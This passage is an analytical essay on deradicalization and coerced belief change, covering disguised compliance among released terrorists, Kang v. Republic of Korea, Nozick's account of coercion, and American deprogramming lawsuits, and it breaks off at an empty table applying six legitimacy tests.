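Keane and colleagues had earlier reviewed the research on why people leave extremism, with or without a program. The most common reasons they found were disillusionment, usually with the group's violence, leaders or other members; a mismatch between a person's abilities and their assigned role; and changes in priorities and relationships. These findings are better evidence of how people change than of whether programs change them, and they suggest that many people leave for reasons that did not come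 from a counselor.

### Disguised compliance

On November 29, 2019, Usman Khan stabbed five people at Fishmongers' Hall in London, killing two. He had been released less than a year earlier after serving a prison sentence for terrorism. He had completed the Healthy Identity Intervention in prison and met mentors from the Desistance and Disengagement Programme after his release. He was attending an event for a scheme in which university students and prisoners study together, and both people he killed were connected with the scheme.

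Khan's record would have looked good on several of the measures above. He had finished one program, was cooperating with another, and attended an event celebrating prisoners' education. Jurors at the 2021 inquest criticized the agencies managing him and wrote that his image as a "poster boy" had created a blind spot. They also heard that before his release the security service had received intelligence that he would return to his old ways. His statements to his mentors were less informative than what he apparently told other people.

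Police shot Khan dead that day, so no court convicted him of the attack. A recidivism rate based on convictions would leave him out.

A few graduates badly damaged the reputation of Saudi Arabia's program. Said Ali al-Shihri came home from Guantanamo in 2007, graduated from the program and became deputy leader of al-Qaeda in Yemen. According to the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern, the Saudi government reported that eleven graduates had returned to terrorism and were on its most-wanted list.

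Lankford and Gillespie (2011), in *Rehabilitating Terrorists Through Counter-Indoctrination*, write that experts had agreed for years that the Saudi program was the best in the world. Then a graduate apparently planned al-Qaeda's attempt to blow up an airliner over the United States on December 25, 2009. Both the praise and the later doubts went beyond the evidence, since relapses have to be compared with the number of graduates. Eleven relapses among 100 graduates would be alarming, while eleven among 3,000 would be a better result than EXIT's.

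Some of these men may have changed sincerely and then relapsed. Khan may have pretended throughout, or he may have meant some of what he said in prison and stopped believing it during a lonely year outside. The Saudi authorities have not published the details of al-Shihri's return to terrorism, so outsiders cannot tell whether he deceived the clerics or changed his mind twice. Successful pretense and sincere change followed by relapse look the same from the outside, but they call for different remedies. Better assessment might catch someone who is pretending, whereas someone who changed and is starting to relapse needs more support after release.

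### Should counselors try to catch liars?

Those who think counselors should look for deceit can point to Khan. Other people rely on counselors' judgments, and a parole board learns very little from a glowing report by someone who never considered that the client might be deceptive. Counselors also know their clients better than anyone else in the system does. Maiberg thinks they need help checking that clients are not lying about their thinking, because most have no standard tools for it. One exit worker told her that a client can hardly trick staff who know him well, and that they get to know him by doing ordinary activities together, such as bowling.

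That worker's confidence is hard to test, because a worker who has been fooled doesn't know it. Psychologists have found in many experiments that people tell lies from truth only slightly better than chance, and experience on the job seems to help little. Even someone very good at detecting lies would wrongly suspect many people, because few participants reoffend. Suppose 30 of 1,000 participants will go back to terrorism, and a counselor correctly suspects 80 percent of those 30 and wrongly suspects 20 percent of the others. He will suspect 24 people who will go back and 194 who won't. About nine in ten of the people he suspects would therefore be wrongly suspected, and his suspicion could keep them in prison.

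The other objection is that suspicion damages the counseling. Every practitioner Maiberg interviewed stressed trust, and clients already have reason to hide their doubts from anyone who reports on them. If the counselor is also looking for signs of insincerity, a sensible client will tell a more convincing story, so trying to detect disguised compliance would create more of it.

The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. Someone has to assess whether a prisoner is dangerous, but it doesn't have to be his counselor. Police and prison intelligence officers can watch what he does when he thinks nobody important is looking, and in Khan's case their observations produced the more accurate warning.

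Separating counseling from parole assessment has drawbacks. The counselor may be the first to hear of a planned attack, so there needs to be a rule about when he must report one, and clients need to know that rule from the start. The parole board also loses the opinion of the person who knows the prisoner best. That seems acceptable where the counselor's opinion would be little better than a guess, but the choice is harder if he has worked with the prisoner for three years.

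### Did coercion change beliefs?

Thought reform was a strong test of whether confinement, exhaustion and constant pressure can reliably change a person's convictions. Robert Jay Lifton contacted his 25 Western subjects again three or four years after their release and concluded that the program had failed as an attempt to win them over to communism. He regarded only one, a priest he calls Father Simon, as a lasting convert. Several others had left prison sounding at least half convinced, but most returned to something close to their earlier outlook, often with lingering fear or guilt.

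Edgar Schein found few real converts among the American soldiers he interviewed. Of the more than 4,000 American prisoners who survived captivity in the Korean War, 21 refused to go home. Some of the 21 probably feared prosecution for informing on other prisoners, and most eventually returned to the West.

Almost all of these people went back to places where most people rejected communism, so nobody around them confirmed their new beliefs. Schein thought a conversion needed that confirmation to last. Chinese people who had gone through thought reform and stayed in China lived among others who professed the same views, and Western researchers could not interview them. Their change may have lasted much longer, and some of it may have been sincere. The follow-ups support only the narrower conclusion that coerced beliefs tend to fade once the coercion and the surrounding agreement stop.

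Some South Korean prisoners never signed a conversion statement, which shows that a government can have almost total control over a person's life for decades and still fail to get a signature. Their cases don't show how often coercion works, because these prisoners were the few left after thousands of others had declared their conversion.

The people who signed are the larger group, and much less is known about what they believed afterwards. A man who signed to stop a beating had strong reason to keep behaving like a convert, so his later good conduct would be equally consistent with sincere change and continued fear.

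In a 2019 white paper, the Chinese government also made a claim about conduct, noting that Xinjiang had gone more than two years without a terrorist attack and crediting its policies. The detentions may have prevented some attacks. But officials had detained many people for ordinary conduct such as praying, and very few of those people would ever have attacked anyone, so the absence of attacks by them is little evidence that their beliefs changed.

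## May a state try to change what people believe, or only what they do?

A government that found a reliable way to change terrorists' beliefs would still have to decide whether it had the right to use it. Researchers disagree about this. *Radicalisation and countering radicalisation* (2024), an academic handbook, begins its part on key debates with a chapter titled "Countering violence or ideas?"

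Suppose a man has been to prison for helping to plan a bombing. He follows the conditions of his release, and everyone who deals with him believes he will never take part in violence again. But he still says his group's attacks were justified. Should the state try to change his mind?

### Leaving lawful opinions alone

Clutterbuck (2015), a counterterrorism researcher, writes in *Deradicalization Programs and Counterterrorism* that people may hold views most others find distasteful, and may express them as long as they act lawfully. Clutterbuck relies on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Article 9 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It lets governments limit how people act on their beliefs, for instance to protect public safety, but not the beliefs themselves.

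Clutterbuck adds that many radicalized people never turn to violence, so a state that acted against opinions would also act against people who would never hurt anyone. Some programs have refrained from acting against opinions. Danish prison programs, for example, have forbidden case managers to ask questions that would intrude on prisoners' political opinions.

Some evidence suggests that violence can end while beliefs stay much the same. Clutterbuck cites a RAND count of 268 terrorist groups that ended between 1968 and 2006. Politics accounted for 43 percent of the endings, policing for 40 percent and military force for 7 percent. A group that turns to politics normally does so to pursue its old aims. *Programs to Deradicalize Extremists Are Necessary and Imperfect*, an article in US Africa Command's magazine ADF, recounts how an Algerian general went to the mountain base of the Islamic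 Salvation Army in 1997 to negotiate with its leader. The leader renounced violence, and the organization eventually laid down its arms. But leaders can keep their followers in line after a deal, so this evidence may not apply to a convict who leaves prison alone, with no leader to restrain him.

Clutterbuck himself wants more than good conduct from people who have been involved in terrorism. He writes that programs should first persuade them to give up violence "and also the desire to use it," and that programs are likely to succeed with broader deradicalization only after that. Someone could apply his principle more strictly and say that a state may ask only for disengagement.

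On that stricter view, the state can hold the released man to his conditions, watch him and prosecute him if he breaks the law, but it must tolerate his opinion of the attacks. It can still punish him for some public expressions of that opinion. Since 2006, it has been a crime in Britain to glorify past attacks in public when the audience could reasonably conclude that they should do the same. He therefore risks prosecution if he tells a rally that the attacks were justified, but not if he tells his brother.

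The view that a state may try to change only what people do is attractive because officials never have to find out what a participant really thinks. But they can then judge him only by his conduct, and a man who plans to return to violence can behave perfectly until he acts.

### Why conduct may not be enough

Rashad Ali, who works with radicalized young people in Britain and is a fellow at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, told ADF that it is dangerous to stop at disengagement. Unless a program also addresses the ideology, he said, "you're just containing it and incubating it." He thinks even a minimal discussion of what drew the person to extremism would help.

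Ali also denies trying to persuade people to think something else. He questions them until they see that their claims contradict the religious tradition they cite. For example, the Islamic State justifies killings with the book *The Management of Savagery*, which Ali says an Islamic scholar can easily refute. But his distinction is hard to maintain, because a counselor needs a view of how to read a tradition to show someone that he has misread it, and a state that hires the counselor is backing that view.

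Boucek and colleagues give a reason for changing militants' beliefs that has little to do with the individual militant. They think that if enough former militants renounce the ideology, it will be fatally discredited, and that even before then militant groups will find it harder to recruit. This gives a state a reason to want a recantation even from a sick old man who could not hurt anyone. South Korea extracted statements from dying prisoners, so the argument needs some limit on what a state may do to get a recantation.

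Clutterbuck gives what may be the best example for Ali's side. Hasib Hussain was 18 when he blew up a London bus on July 7, 2005, killing 13 people. He was unknown to the police, but his school exercise books were full of supportive references to al-Qaeda, which were not a crime to write. A chief constable told a parliamentary inquiry in 2009 that the question for him was whether someone should have challenged the boy. A state that waits for illegal conduct would have had nothing to act on. But nobody knows how many other pupils wrote similar things and grew out of them, and a teacher could have challenged Hussain without a government program.

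EXIT-Germany also expects its clients to overcome the ideology, but they come to it for help, so its practice does little to show that a state may require people to do so.

Ali would presumably want someone to argue with the released man. If he thinks the attacks were right in the circumstances, he could one day decide that those circumstances have returned. Omar Ashour, who studies how armed groups give up violence, proposes a narrower test than "mainstream values." He told ADF that a deradicalized person shuns violence as a political tool and also takes "the extra step of delegitimizing it," but does not have to become moderate. The released man has shunned violence but arguably has not delegitimized it.

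Whether a state may ask a released prisoner to reject political violence depends on which violence he has to reject. In 2022 Michelle O'Neill, who later became First Minister of Northern Ireland, told the BBC that there had been no alternative to the IRA's campaign at the time but that there was one now. Most people who are not pacifists think some past political violence was right. If the prisoner holds a view like O'Neill's, he has given up violence for the present and disagrees with the state about history. He is more worrying if he thinks anyone in the same position today should do what he did. A counselor would have to talk to him to find out which view he holds, which is a good argument for offering the conversation.

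### Punishment as moral education

Ali's argument is about danger. The American philosopher Jean Hampton gave a different reason for caring what offenders think in her 1984 essay "The Moral Education Theory of Punishment." She held that nobody deserves to be harmed, whatever they have done. Because punishment hurts, she thought its justification must include some good for the person punished, and that this good was learning why the act was wrong.

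Course notes from Pomona College describe Hampton's view that the law puts a barrier in front of certain actions. An animal hurt at a barrier learns to stay away from it, but a human being can also ask why the barrier is there. Punishment should therefore lead the wrongdoer to think about the moral reasons for the law and reject the action for those reasons, "rather than for the self-interested reason of avoiding pain." A system that relied on deterrence alone would treat people as if they could not reason. Hampton thought the public should learn the same lesson.

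Hampton's theory requires more than good conduct, because a terrorist who stops only because he fears prison has not learned what she wanted him to learn. Her approach also respects the offender in a way that thought reform did not, because he has to make the decision himself. The lesson covers only why his act was wrong, not which party or religion is right.

A state can teach a thief that stealing is wrong without discussing his politics or religion. But a terrorist usually has a political or religious argument for what he did, and nobody can explain why he was wrong without answering it. The state then has to argue that his scripture does not permit the killing, or that his people's grievances do not excuse it.

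One student in the Pomona class thought punishment would mostly educate people who already knew that they had done wrong. Another worried about Hampton's assumption that there are objective moral truths to teach. The instructor agreed that Hampton did not need this assumption, since a society could use punishment to teach its own moral code. But then any government could use the theory to justify its punishments, including one that punishes people for praying.

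Hampton later gave up the theory as a full justification of punishment. Dagger (2011), in *Jean Hampton's Theory of Punishment*, traces the change to about 1988 and quotes her reasons. She came to think the moral message would be lost on too many criminals, among them "revolutionary zealots." If education were the only justification, there would be no good reason to punish such people, however terrible their crimes. She also thought the theory neglected victims.

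She argued instead that someone who commits a crime treats the victim as worth less than himself, and that punishment denies this by defeating him. She still believed that states had some obligation to educate offenders morally. Dagger agrees that moral education is a plausible aim of punishment but doubts that it can be the whole justification.

Under the 1984 theory, the released man's punishment has failed, or at least is unfinished, because he knows that bombing leads to prison but still does not see why it was wrong. The state would have a reason to keep trying, but Hampton wanted him to decide for himself, so it could not hold him until he agreed. Her later theory handles his case better, because by sentencing him the state has already denied that his victims mattered less than his cause, whether or not he accepts it. The state can go on condemning the attacks at memorials and in schools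 without his agreement.

### Who decides what is extreme

Hampton meant lessons about why crimes are wrong. Critics of European programs argue that governments have tried to teach much more than that, to people who had committed no crime. For *The Concept and Practice of De-radicalisation in the PREVENT Strand*, Elshimi (2015) interviewed 27 practitioners who worked on Prevent, the part of Britain's counterterrorism strategy that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. They described deradicalization in 28 ways, which he sorted into four aims, only the first of them directly about violence: getting people away from violence, countering an ideology, integrating people into society, and empowering the young.

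Elshimi focuses on Channel, Prevent's program for people whom officials consider vulnerable to radicalization, many of whom had never been violent. He concludes that the real goal is to produce Muslims with acceptable opinions about theology and foreign policy, and that officials preferred to work with Muslim experts who represented a "government sanctioned Islam."

Earlier statements by British officials support part of this. In May 2015 Mak Chishty, a Scotland Yard commander, said the authorities should be "less precious about the private space," though he denied wanting to invade private thoughts. In July the prime minister, David Cameron, warned that "you don't have to support violence to subscribe to certain intolerant ideas," and he thought such ideas created a climate in which extremists could flourish.

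Elshimi's larger theory is less convincing. He borrows the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of "technologies of the self," the ways people work on their own thoughts and conduct, sometimes with others' help, to become a different kind of person. Schools and psychotherapy also fit this description, so it does not show that Channel does anything wrong. Twenty-eight descriptions from 27 people may also be better evidence of confusion than of a plan to remake Muslim identity. He interviewed the people who deliver the program, so his study provides little evidence of how it affected those who received it.

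The Danish government's 2009 action plan defined extremism partly by ideas, including anti-democratic ideologies and intolerance of other people's views. Lindekilde's *Neo-liberal Governing of “Radicals”* compares the plan to campaigns against smoking and obesity. Officials banned very little and instead used mentors, civics lessons and information to try to get young people to make the right choices themselves. Mentoring was voluntary, and there was no penalty for refusing it.

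Lindekilde argues that the plan was nonetheless an attempt to turn "radicals" into active, liberal citizens, and that officials directed it mainly at Muslims. The plan called for extra inspections of 25 independent schools to check that they prepared students for life in a free and democratic society. Half of the first ten had mostly Muslim students, although Muslim schools made up only about 5 percent of Denmark's independent schools. The headmaster of a Catholic school on the list suspected that inspectors had included it as an "alibi." Lindekilde interviewed 17 Muslims from the kind of community the plan targeted and found them skeptical that it would work. He warns that the plan could push some people toward the identities it was supposed to prevent, but he does not claim to have measured this.

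These criticisms are strong against programs for people who have only said or read the wrong things, but weaker against counseling for the released man. A court convicted him, and his opinion is about killing people rather than about Islam or British foreign policy. Elshimi and Lindekilde do give a reason to ask whether his counselor would stop at that opinion. A counselor working from the Danish definition could reasonably go on to the man's views of democracy and tolerance, and would then be correcting opinions that millions of law-abiding people share.

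Deradicalization programs also raise a question of equal treatment. Parole boards often consider whether a burglar or a murderer regrets his crime, so a state that worries about unrepentant offenders in general is applying an ordinary rule to a released extremist. But if it worries only about unrepentant Muslims or separatists, it probably objects to his religion or politics.

### Kang v. Republic of Korea

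Unequal treatment was central to *Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003), a UN Human Rights Committee decision that is the closest thing to a legal ruling on this subject. The Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its decisions are the most authoritative readings of the treaty, though they do not bind governments as a court's judgments do.

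In 1984 Kang handed out pamphlets criticizing South Korea's military government and made an illegal trip to North Korea. Security agents arrested him without a warrant in July 1985 and held him for 36 days. He said they tortured him during that time until he confessed to being a North Korean spy. A Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison, relying on the confession. The government never withdrew its claim that he was an agent who had plotted to destroy an American cultural center. Kang called this claim libelous and said that the secrets he had supposedly passed on were public knowledge.

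Prison officials classified him as a communist, which he denied. Their classification system offered prisoners better treatment for renouncing their politics. He refused to convert and spent 13 years in solitary confinement. In 1992 he and 41 other prisoners asked South Korea's Constitutional Court to strike down the system, but the court ruled that they had missed the deadline. He left prison under an amnesty in February 1999.

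The UN Human Rights Committee could not judge his trial or the alleged torture, because both took place before South Korea accepted its complaints procedure in July 1990. On his treatment in prison, it found that the government had violated these parts of the Covenant:

- Article 18(1), on freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and Article 19(1), on the right to hold opinions without interference. It read both together with Article 26, which forbids discrimination.
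- Article 10(1), which requires humane treatment of prisoners, and Article 10(3), which makes their reformation and social rehabilitation the essential aim of imprisonment.

The Committee found the conversion system coercive. It said officials applied the system "in discriminatory fashion" and used the prospect of better treatment and parole "to alter the political opinion of an inmate." The government had not shown that this was necessary for any purpose the treaty recognizes. The Committee also said that such a long period of solitary confinement would need the most serious justification, and that the only apparent reason for it was Kang's "presumed political opinion."

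Rewards counted as coercion in this case. Officials could violate Kang's rights under Articles 18 and 19 even without physical force, by offering prisoners a better life in exchange for changing their opinions, at least when they offered it selectively.

The Committee also rejected a substitute that seemed to regulate only conduct. In 1998 South Korea replaced conversion with an oath to obey the law. It said the oath was voluntary and noted that 49 people had left prison without taking it, but the Committee found the system still coercive. The Committee had already objected in 1999 that officials demanded the oath mainly from people convicted under the National Security Law, and that the oath bound them to obey a law that violated the Covenant. Asking a released prisoner to promise good conduct is therefore acceptable only if the law he must obey does not restrict his opinions.

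### What the Committee left open

Kang also relied on Article 18(2), which forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt the religion or belief he chooses. This looks like the obvious provision for his case, but the UN Human Rights Committee made no finding on it and did not explain why. The Committee instead treated the system as a restriction on expressing and manifesting beliefs, which the Covenant allows governments to limit for reasons such as public safety. That is a strange way to describe pressure on a man to change his mind, and it suggests that a government with a better justification might have won.

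The Committee closed part of this gap in 2011 in its general guidance on Article 19. It said that governments may make no exceptions to the right to hold opinions, that any effort to coerce people into holding or not holding an opinion is prohibited, and that freedom of expression includes the freedom not to express one. But it still did not fully explain how much pressure amounts to coercion.

Britain's civil restrictions on terrorism suspects can require someone to attend counseling, on pain of prosecution, without requiring him to profess anything. One argument for such a rule is that it punishes him for something he does and doesn't reward him for announcing a new opinion. But its purpose is still to change what he thinks, and the Committee mentioned that purpose in describing what was wrong with the Korean system. The Committee mentioned the inducements and the discrimination in the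 same sentence, and never said which of the three would have been enough by itself.

The UN Human Rights Committee cannot have meant that every attempt to change a prisoner's outlook is a violation, because Article 10(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges governments to try to reform prisoners. In 1992 the Committee had complained that South Korea's re-education was not "rehabilitation in the normal sense of the term," but it did not say how far normal rehabilitation may go.

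How the state chooses participants probably matters a great deal. Courts in many countries order men who beat their partners to attend courses that challenge their attitudes toward women, and few people regard this as an attack on freedom of thought. A course for people convicted of political violence of any kind is similar. A course for suspects is closer to the Korean system if officials suspect them partly because of what they have read or said.

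On this reading, the state could probably require the released man to attend a course about his offense, as long as it makes similar demands of other violent offenders and his freedom does not depend on his conclusions. That last condition fails if the counselor's notes go to an official who can send him back to prison.

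## When is a method of changing beliefs legitimate?

When people have gone to court over attempts to change their beliefs, judges have mostly looked at how the persuaders treated them, and much less at whether the new belief was better. Those rulings and the research on the programs described so far suggest six questions to ask about any method.

1. Can the person refuse without penalty? This comes from the UN Human Rights Committee's decision on Yong-Joo Kang, whose prison offered better treatment and a prospect of parole to men who renounced their politics. A penalty means losing something he would otherwise have had.
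2. Does he know who is trying to persuade him, and why? No ruling lies behind this question, which is a synthesis from practice. EXIT-Germany's staff tell callers at the start what they would have to report, whereas many Saudi detainees took their counselors for interrogators. A listener who knows what a speaker wants can allow for it.
3. Does the method work by reasons he can weigh, or by isolation, exhaustion and fear? Robert Jay Lifton's interviews with people who had been through Chinese thought reform are the source for the three pressures. The European Court of Human Rights defines coercion more narrowly, as "the use of force or intimidation" to make someone change his religion against his will, according to Human Rights Without Frontiers' *2013 ECHR Jurisprudence on Some Sect Cult Issues* (2024). The philosophical essay from Cardiff University supplies the positive half, since it argues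 that extremists respond to reasons as well as to practical rewards.
4. Is the target a belief tied to violence, or dissent as such? Clutterbuck's defense of lawful opinions, in his essay for the Middle East Institute, is the source.
5. Does someone independent judge the outcome, and can he appeal? This comes from two American cases about religious groups, the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980) and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Eilers v. Coy* (1984). In each, a judge objected that relatives had confined an adult without authority from a court or a qualified professional.
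6. Can he answer back, and could the program change its own view? This is also a synthesis. The nearest precedent is the Yemeni judge Hamoud al-Hitar's proposal that whichever side turned out to be wrong would follow the other. Officials can be mistaken about what is dangerous, and they are unlikely to find out if the people they counsel cannot argue with them.

### Two prisoners

The question about refusal is hardest to apply in a prison, where the staff control nearly everything in a prisoner's life. Suppose Paul is serving ten years for helping to plan a bombing and may leave after seven if he completes counseling. Viktor is being held without a sentence, and officials will release him only when he says he holds the belief they want. Both men can get home sooner by cooperating, so both have a reason to please their counselors.

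If Paul refuses counseling, he serves the ten years a court gave him for his crime, just as he would have without the program. The program only adds an option, so it resembles an offer. If Viktor refuses, he stays locked up for as long as he keeps refusing. Without the program, officials would have had to charge him or let him go. They are withholding his freedom to get him to agree, which makes their proposal a threat.

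The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in his 1969 essay "Coercion" that, roughly, a threat makes a person worse off than he would be in the normal course of events, and an offer makes him better off. Nozick recognized that "normal" is hard to define. He imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with what he is entitled to. Viktor is in a similar position, because after two years in detention, release may feel like a gift even though he was entitled to it all along.

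Paul's case also depends on the comparison. Suppose his ten-year sentence originally came with automatic release after seven, and the government then made that release conditional on counseling. If he refused, he would now serve three years more than he had expected. Something like this happened in Britain in 2020, when Parliament ended automatic early release for terrorist prisoners, including those already serving their sentences. A legislature could get the same result by lengthening every sentence and then letting prisoners earn back the extra years.

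Like Paul, Kang had been sentenced by a court. But ordinary prisoners with life sentences could get parole without renouncing anything, while unconverted prisoners like him could not. A political prisoner should therefore be compared with someone who has the same sentence but different politics. By that standard, Kang was much worse off for refusing to convert.

The U.S. Supreme Court split over a similar problem in *McKune v. Lile* (2002). Kansas prison officials ordered Robert Lile, a convicted rapist, into a treatment program a few years before his scheduled release. The program required him to sign an "Admission of Responsibility" for his crime and disclose any others, with no promise that prosecutors would not use what he said. If he refused, he would lose privileges and be moved to a maximum-security unit.

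The Department of Justice's *McKune v. Lile*, a brief supporting Kansas, described moving prisoners out of their cells and cutting their privileges for refusing the program as "encouraging" them to take part. Colb (2002), in *The Ostrich Approach to Constitutional Interpretation*, called the same consequences a "penalty." Five of the nine justices sided with Kansas, partly because refusing did not lengthen Lile's sentence. Everyone agreed on what would happen to Lile, but they disputed whether he had any claim to the cell and privileges he already had.

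### Is any consent in custody free?

A critic could reject both descriptions and say that no prisoner can freely consent to anything his jailers propose. Prison staff control his visits, his food and often his release date, and he can't go home to think it over. The terrorism researchers Boaz Ganor and Ophir Falk wrote in 2013 that Israeli prison authorities could reward Palestinian prisoners who attended deradicalization sessions with family visits and phone calls, and restrict both for those who didn't. In a place like that, almost anything can become an inducement. Three years of freedom is also such a large reward that hardly anyone in Paul's position would turn it down.

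The critic is right that Paul is under pressure, but an offer is not coercive just because it is very attractive. Patients agree to surgery because they will die without it, and their consent still counts. If the government withdrew the offer to protect Paul's freedom of choice, he would spend three more years in prison. Some prisoners also refuse, including Lile and the 49 South Koreans who left prison without taking the oath to obey the law.

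Still, the objection shows that consent in custody can justify only some methods. Paul's agreement is enough to justify conversations that would be harmless anyway, but not drugs or sleep deprivation. His counselor can also learn almost nothing from it about whether he is sincere.

If Paul only has to attend and take part to earn the three years, he can keep his opinions. If a counselor must certify that his thinking has changed, his position for those three years is close to Viktor's. His end date still protects him, because he can refuse, wait, and leave with his opinions intact.

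In Northern Ireland, the British and Irish governments did not ask prisoners about their beliefs, so no one had to pretend to have changed his mind. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, prisoners could leave early if their group kept to its ceasefire and they kept to their release conditions. Horgan and Braddock cite research on 450 prisoners released this way, of whom 20 lost their licenses, 16 of them after police re-arrested them for terrorism-related activity. One flaw was that a man could go back to prison because other members of his group had broken the ceasefire.

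### Deprogramming

From the early 1970s, some American families hired "deprogrammers" rather than wait for a court or a counselor. The deprogrammers confined relatives who had joined new religious movements and argued with them until they gave up the group. Ted Patrick invented the practice after his son became involved with a group called the Children of God.

Susan Jungclaus Peterson's parents were typical of the families in these cases. Susan had finished second in her high school class, but her college grades fell after she joined The Way, a religious group that raised money by selling taped courses. She sold the car her father had given her and waited tables to pay her contributions. By the spring of 1976, when she was 21, her parents found her pale, exhausted and distant. After reading about cults and talking to former members of The Way, they concluded that the group had manipulated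 her into psychological bondage.

Susan's father picked her up from college and, instead of going home, drove to a house in Minneapolis where a self-styled deprogrammer named Kathy Mills was waiting. He took Susan, kicking and screaming, to a basement bedroom. She curled up on the bed with her fingers in her ears while he begged her to listen. She later testified that Mills had told her papers were ready to commit her to a state hospital.

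On the third day Susan became friendly. Over the next two weeks she played softball in a park, went roller-skating and flew to Ohio, where an FBI agent asked whether she was safe. Then her parents asked her to sign an agreement releasing them from liability. She refused, walked outside and waved at a passing police car. She then returned to The Way and sued.

A jury found Mills and the owner of the house liable for emotional distress but cleared everyone of false imprisonment, and the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld the verdict. The majority thought that The Way had impaired Susan's ability to consent and that she had recovered it during the first three days. It therefore concluded from her later cooperation that those three days were not false imprisonment either.

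This reasoning is circular. Susan's resistance counted as a sign of impaired judgment and her cooperation as a sign of recovery, so nothing she could have said in the basement would have counted as a sound refusal. By the same logic, her return to The Way could only mean that her judgment had failed again.

The majority also described The Way's recruiting as "coercive persuasion," a term from research on Americans held by the Chinese. The term describes the confinement in the basement at least as well. Justice Otis, who dissented, pointed out that a confined person may assent "possibly from exhaustion or fatigue." Justice Wahl wrote that parents may try to change an adult child's mind by speech, but not by physical restraint. She cited a Michigan kidnapping case in which the court held that later consent does not cover earlier acts.

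### Pretending to be convinced

In August 1982, relatives and hired deprogrammers seized William Eilers, who was on crutches, and his pregnant wife Sandy outside a clinic in Minnesota. The couple belonged to a strict Christian group called the Disciples of the Lord Jesus Christ. The captors had agreed in advance to hold William for a week whether or not he consented. They handcuffed him to a bed for at least two days in a room with boarded windows. After several days he pretended to agree with them, and he escaped by jumping out of a car.

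The deprogrammers relied on the ruling against Susan Peterson, but Judge MacLaughlin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected the comparison because Susan could have left during most of her stay and William never could. The judge wrote that many people in William's position would feign consent, so his apparent agreement was not a defense. His captors' wish to help him was not a defense either.

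Jason Scott's case did the most to end deprogramming in the United States. His mother had brought her family into a Pentecostal church in Washington State and later left it, but Jason and his two younger brothers wanted to stay. A volunteer for the Cult Awareness Network, an organization that advised worried families, put her in touch with a deprogrammer named Rick Ross. He persuaded the two younger brothers to give up the church.

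Phoenix New Times' *What's $2.995 Million Between Former Enemies?* reports that around the start of 1991, three men handcuffed 18-year-old Jason Scott, taped his mouth shut and pushed him into a van. They held him in a beach house for five days. Scott testified that the deprogrammer Rick Ross ridiculed his beliefs day after day and gave him no chance to reply. On the fourth day, Scott began to fake tears and remorse. Ross suggested a celebratory dinner with the family, and at the restaurant Scott went to the restroom, ran outside and called the police.

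In 1995 a federal jury awarded Scott nearly $5 million, including $1,087,500 from the Cult Awareness Network, according to The Seattle Times' *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999). The network went bankrupt, although Scott never claimed that its paid staff knew about the abduction. His lawyer was a Scientologist, and a coalition that included Scientologists bought the network's name. The Church of Scientology therefore had its own reasons to want the lawsuit to succeed, but that doesn't change what the men in the van did. Deprogramming almost stopped in North America after the verdict, and families turned mainly to "exit counseling," in which the member agrees to talk and can leave.

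### Does a true belief justify force?

Susan's parents may well have been right about The Way. In one of its guides, the group told recruiters to look for people whose resistance was low because of "loneliness, worry over exams, or other adolescent crises." If a group recruits like that and its teachings are false, holding someone for a few days until she sees that they are false could look like a rescue.

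Families had a serious argument for confinement, that members of these groups would not listen otherwise. The Cardiff essay agrees that reasons have no effect on a person who refuses to attend to them, as Susan did when she put her fingers in her ears. But being locked in a basement gave her a new reason to stop listening, and it gave William Eilers and Jason Scott a reason to lie. Ross believed Scott and took him out to dinner. Someone who has good reasons for a belief can offer them to a person who is free to leave, as exit counselors do. A society that lets adults choose their religion has to accept that some people will never listen.

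Preventing danger is a better justification for intervention than correcting false beliefs. Judge MacLaughlin assumed, for the sake of argument, that William Eilers was suicidal, as his family claimed. Even then, relatives could restrain him only if they reasonably believed that physical harm was imminent, used the least restrictive means, and held him no longer than it took to get him to the proper authorities. His captors never called the police or a doctor. The rule did not depend on whether his group's teachings were true.

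Governments can also claim to be acting for someone's own good. In June 1984, Catalan police drove adults from a group they regarded as a sect to a hotel outside Barcelona and handed them over to their families. Guards kept them in their rooms for three days, with planks over the windows. The detainees said that a psychologist and a psychiatrist then tried to deprogram them. Spanish courts acquitted the officials. One court called their motive "philanthropic," and Spain's Supreme Court said that the group members and their families had consented.

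In *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that Spain had violated the right to liberty. It did not rule separately on freedom of religion, so the judgment does not settle whether officials may try to change sect members' beliefs without detaining them.

### Does later gratitude justify force?

Some people were later glad to have been deprogrammed. Sandy Eilers never went back to the group. She divorced William, who was still a member when the judge ruled, and kept custody of their son. If she came to believe that her family had saved her, her opinion should carry some weight, since she knew the group from the inside.

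But people deciding whether to use force can't know whether the person will later be grateful. The relatives seized husband and wife on the same afternoon and could not have known that one would stay out of the group and the other would sue. A rule that permits force whenever the person will later be grateful therefore permits it whenever the captors feel confident, as Ross did.

The method itself may also produce gratitude. Some Americans left Chinese prisons thanking the government for their light sentences, and a thorough enough program of thought reform would make everyone grateful. Gratitude is more convincing from someone who still feels it after living freely for years among people who disagree with each other.

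It is also unclear when to ask whether the person approves. Shortly after the verdict, Scott told Christianity Today that he had felt "absolutely attacked in every direction." About a year later he made peace with his mother and settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's professional services. His new lawyer warned against reading this as an endorsement of Ross's methods. CESNUR's *The Crisis of the U.S. Anti-Cult Movement* (1999), which is openly hostile to groups like the Cult Awareness Network, reports that Scott changed his mind several times about the attempt to deprogram him. If later approval could make the abduction legitimate, its legitimacy would have changed each time he changed his mind.

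Gratitude can still matter between the people involved. Scott was free to forgive Ross and give up most of the money, but he could not give Ross permission to do the same to someone else's son.

### The six tests applied

The table applies the tests to six programs. The British row covers people on probation whom officials have required to join the Desistance and Disengagement Programme. The entries are judgments, and a reasonable reader could reach the opposite verdict on some of them.

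| Program | Can he refuse without penalty? | Does he know who and why? | Reasons rather than pressure? | Only beliefs tied to violence? | Independent judge and appeal? | Can he answer back and change its view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
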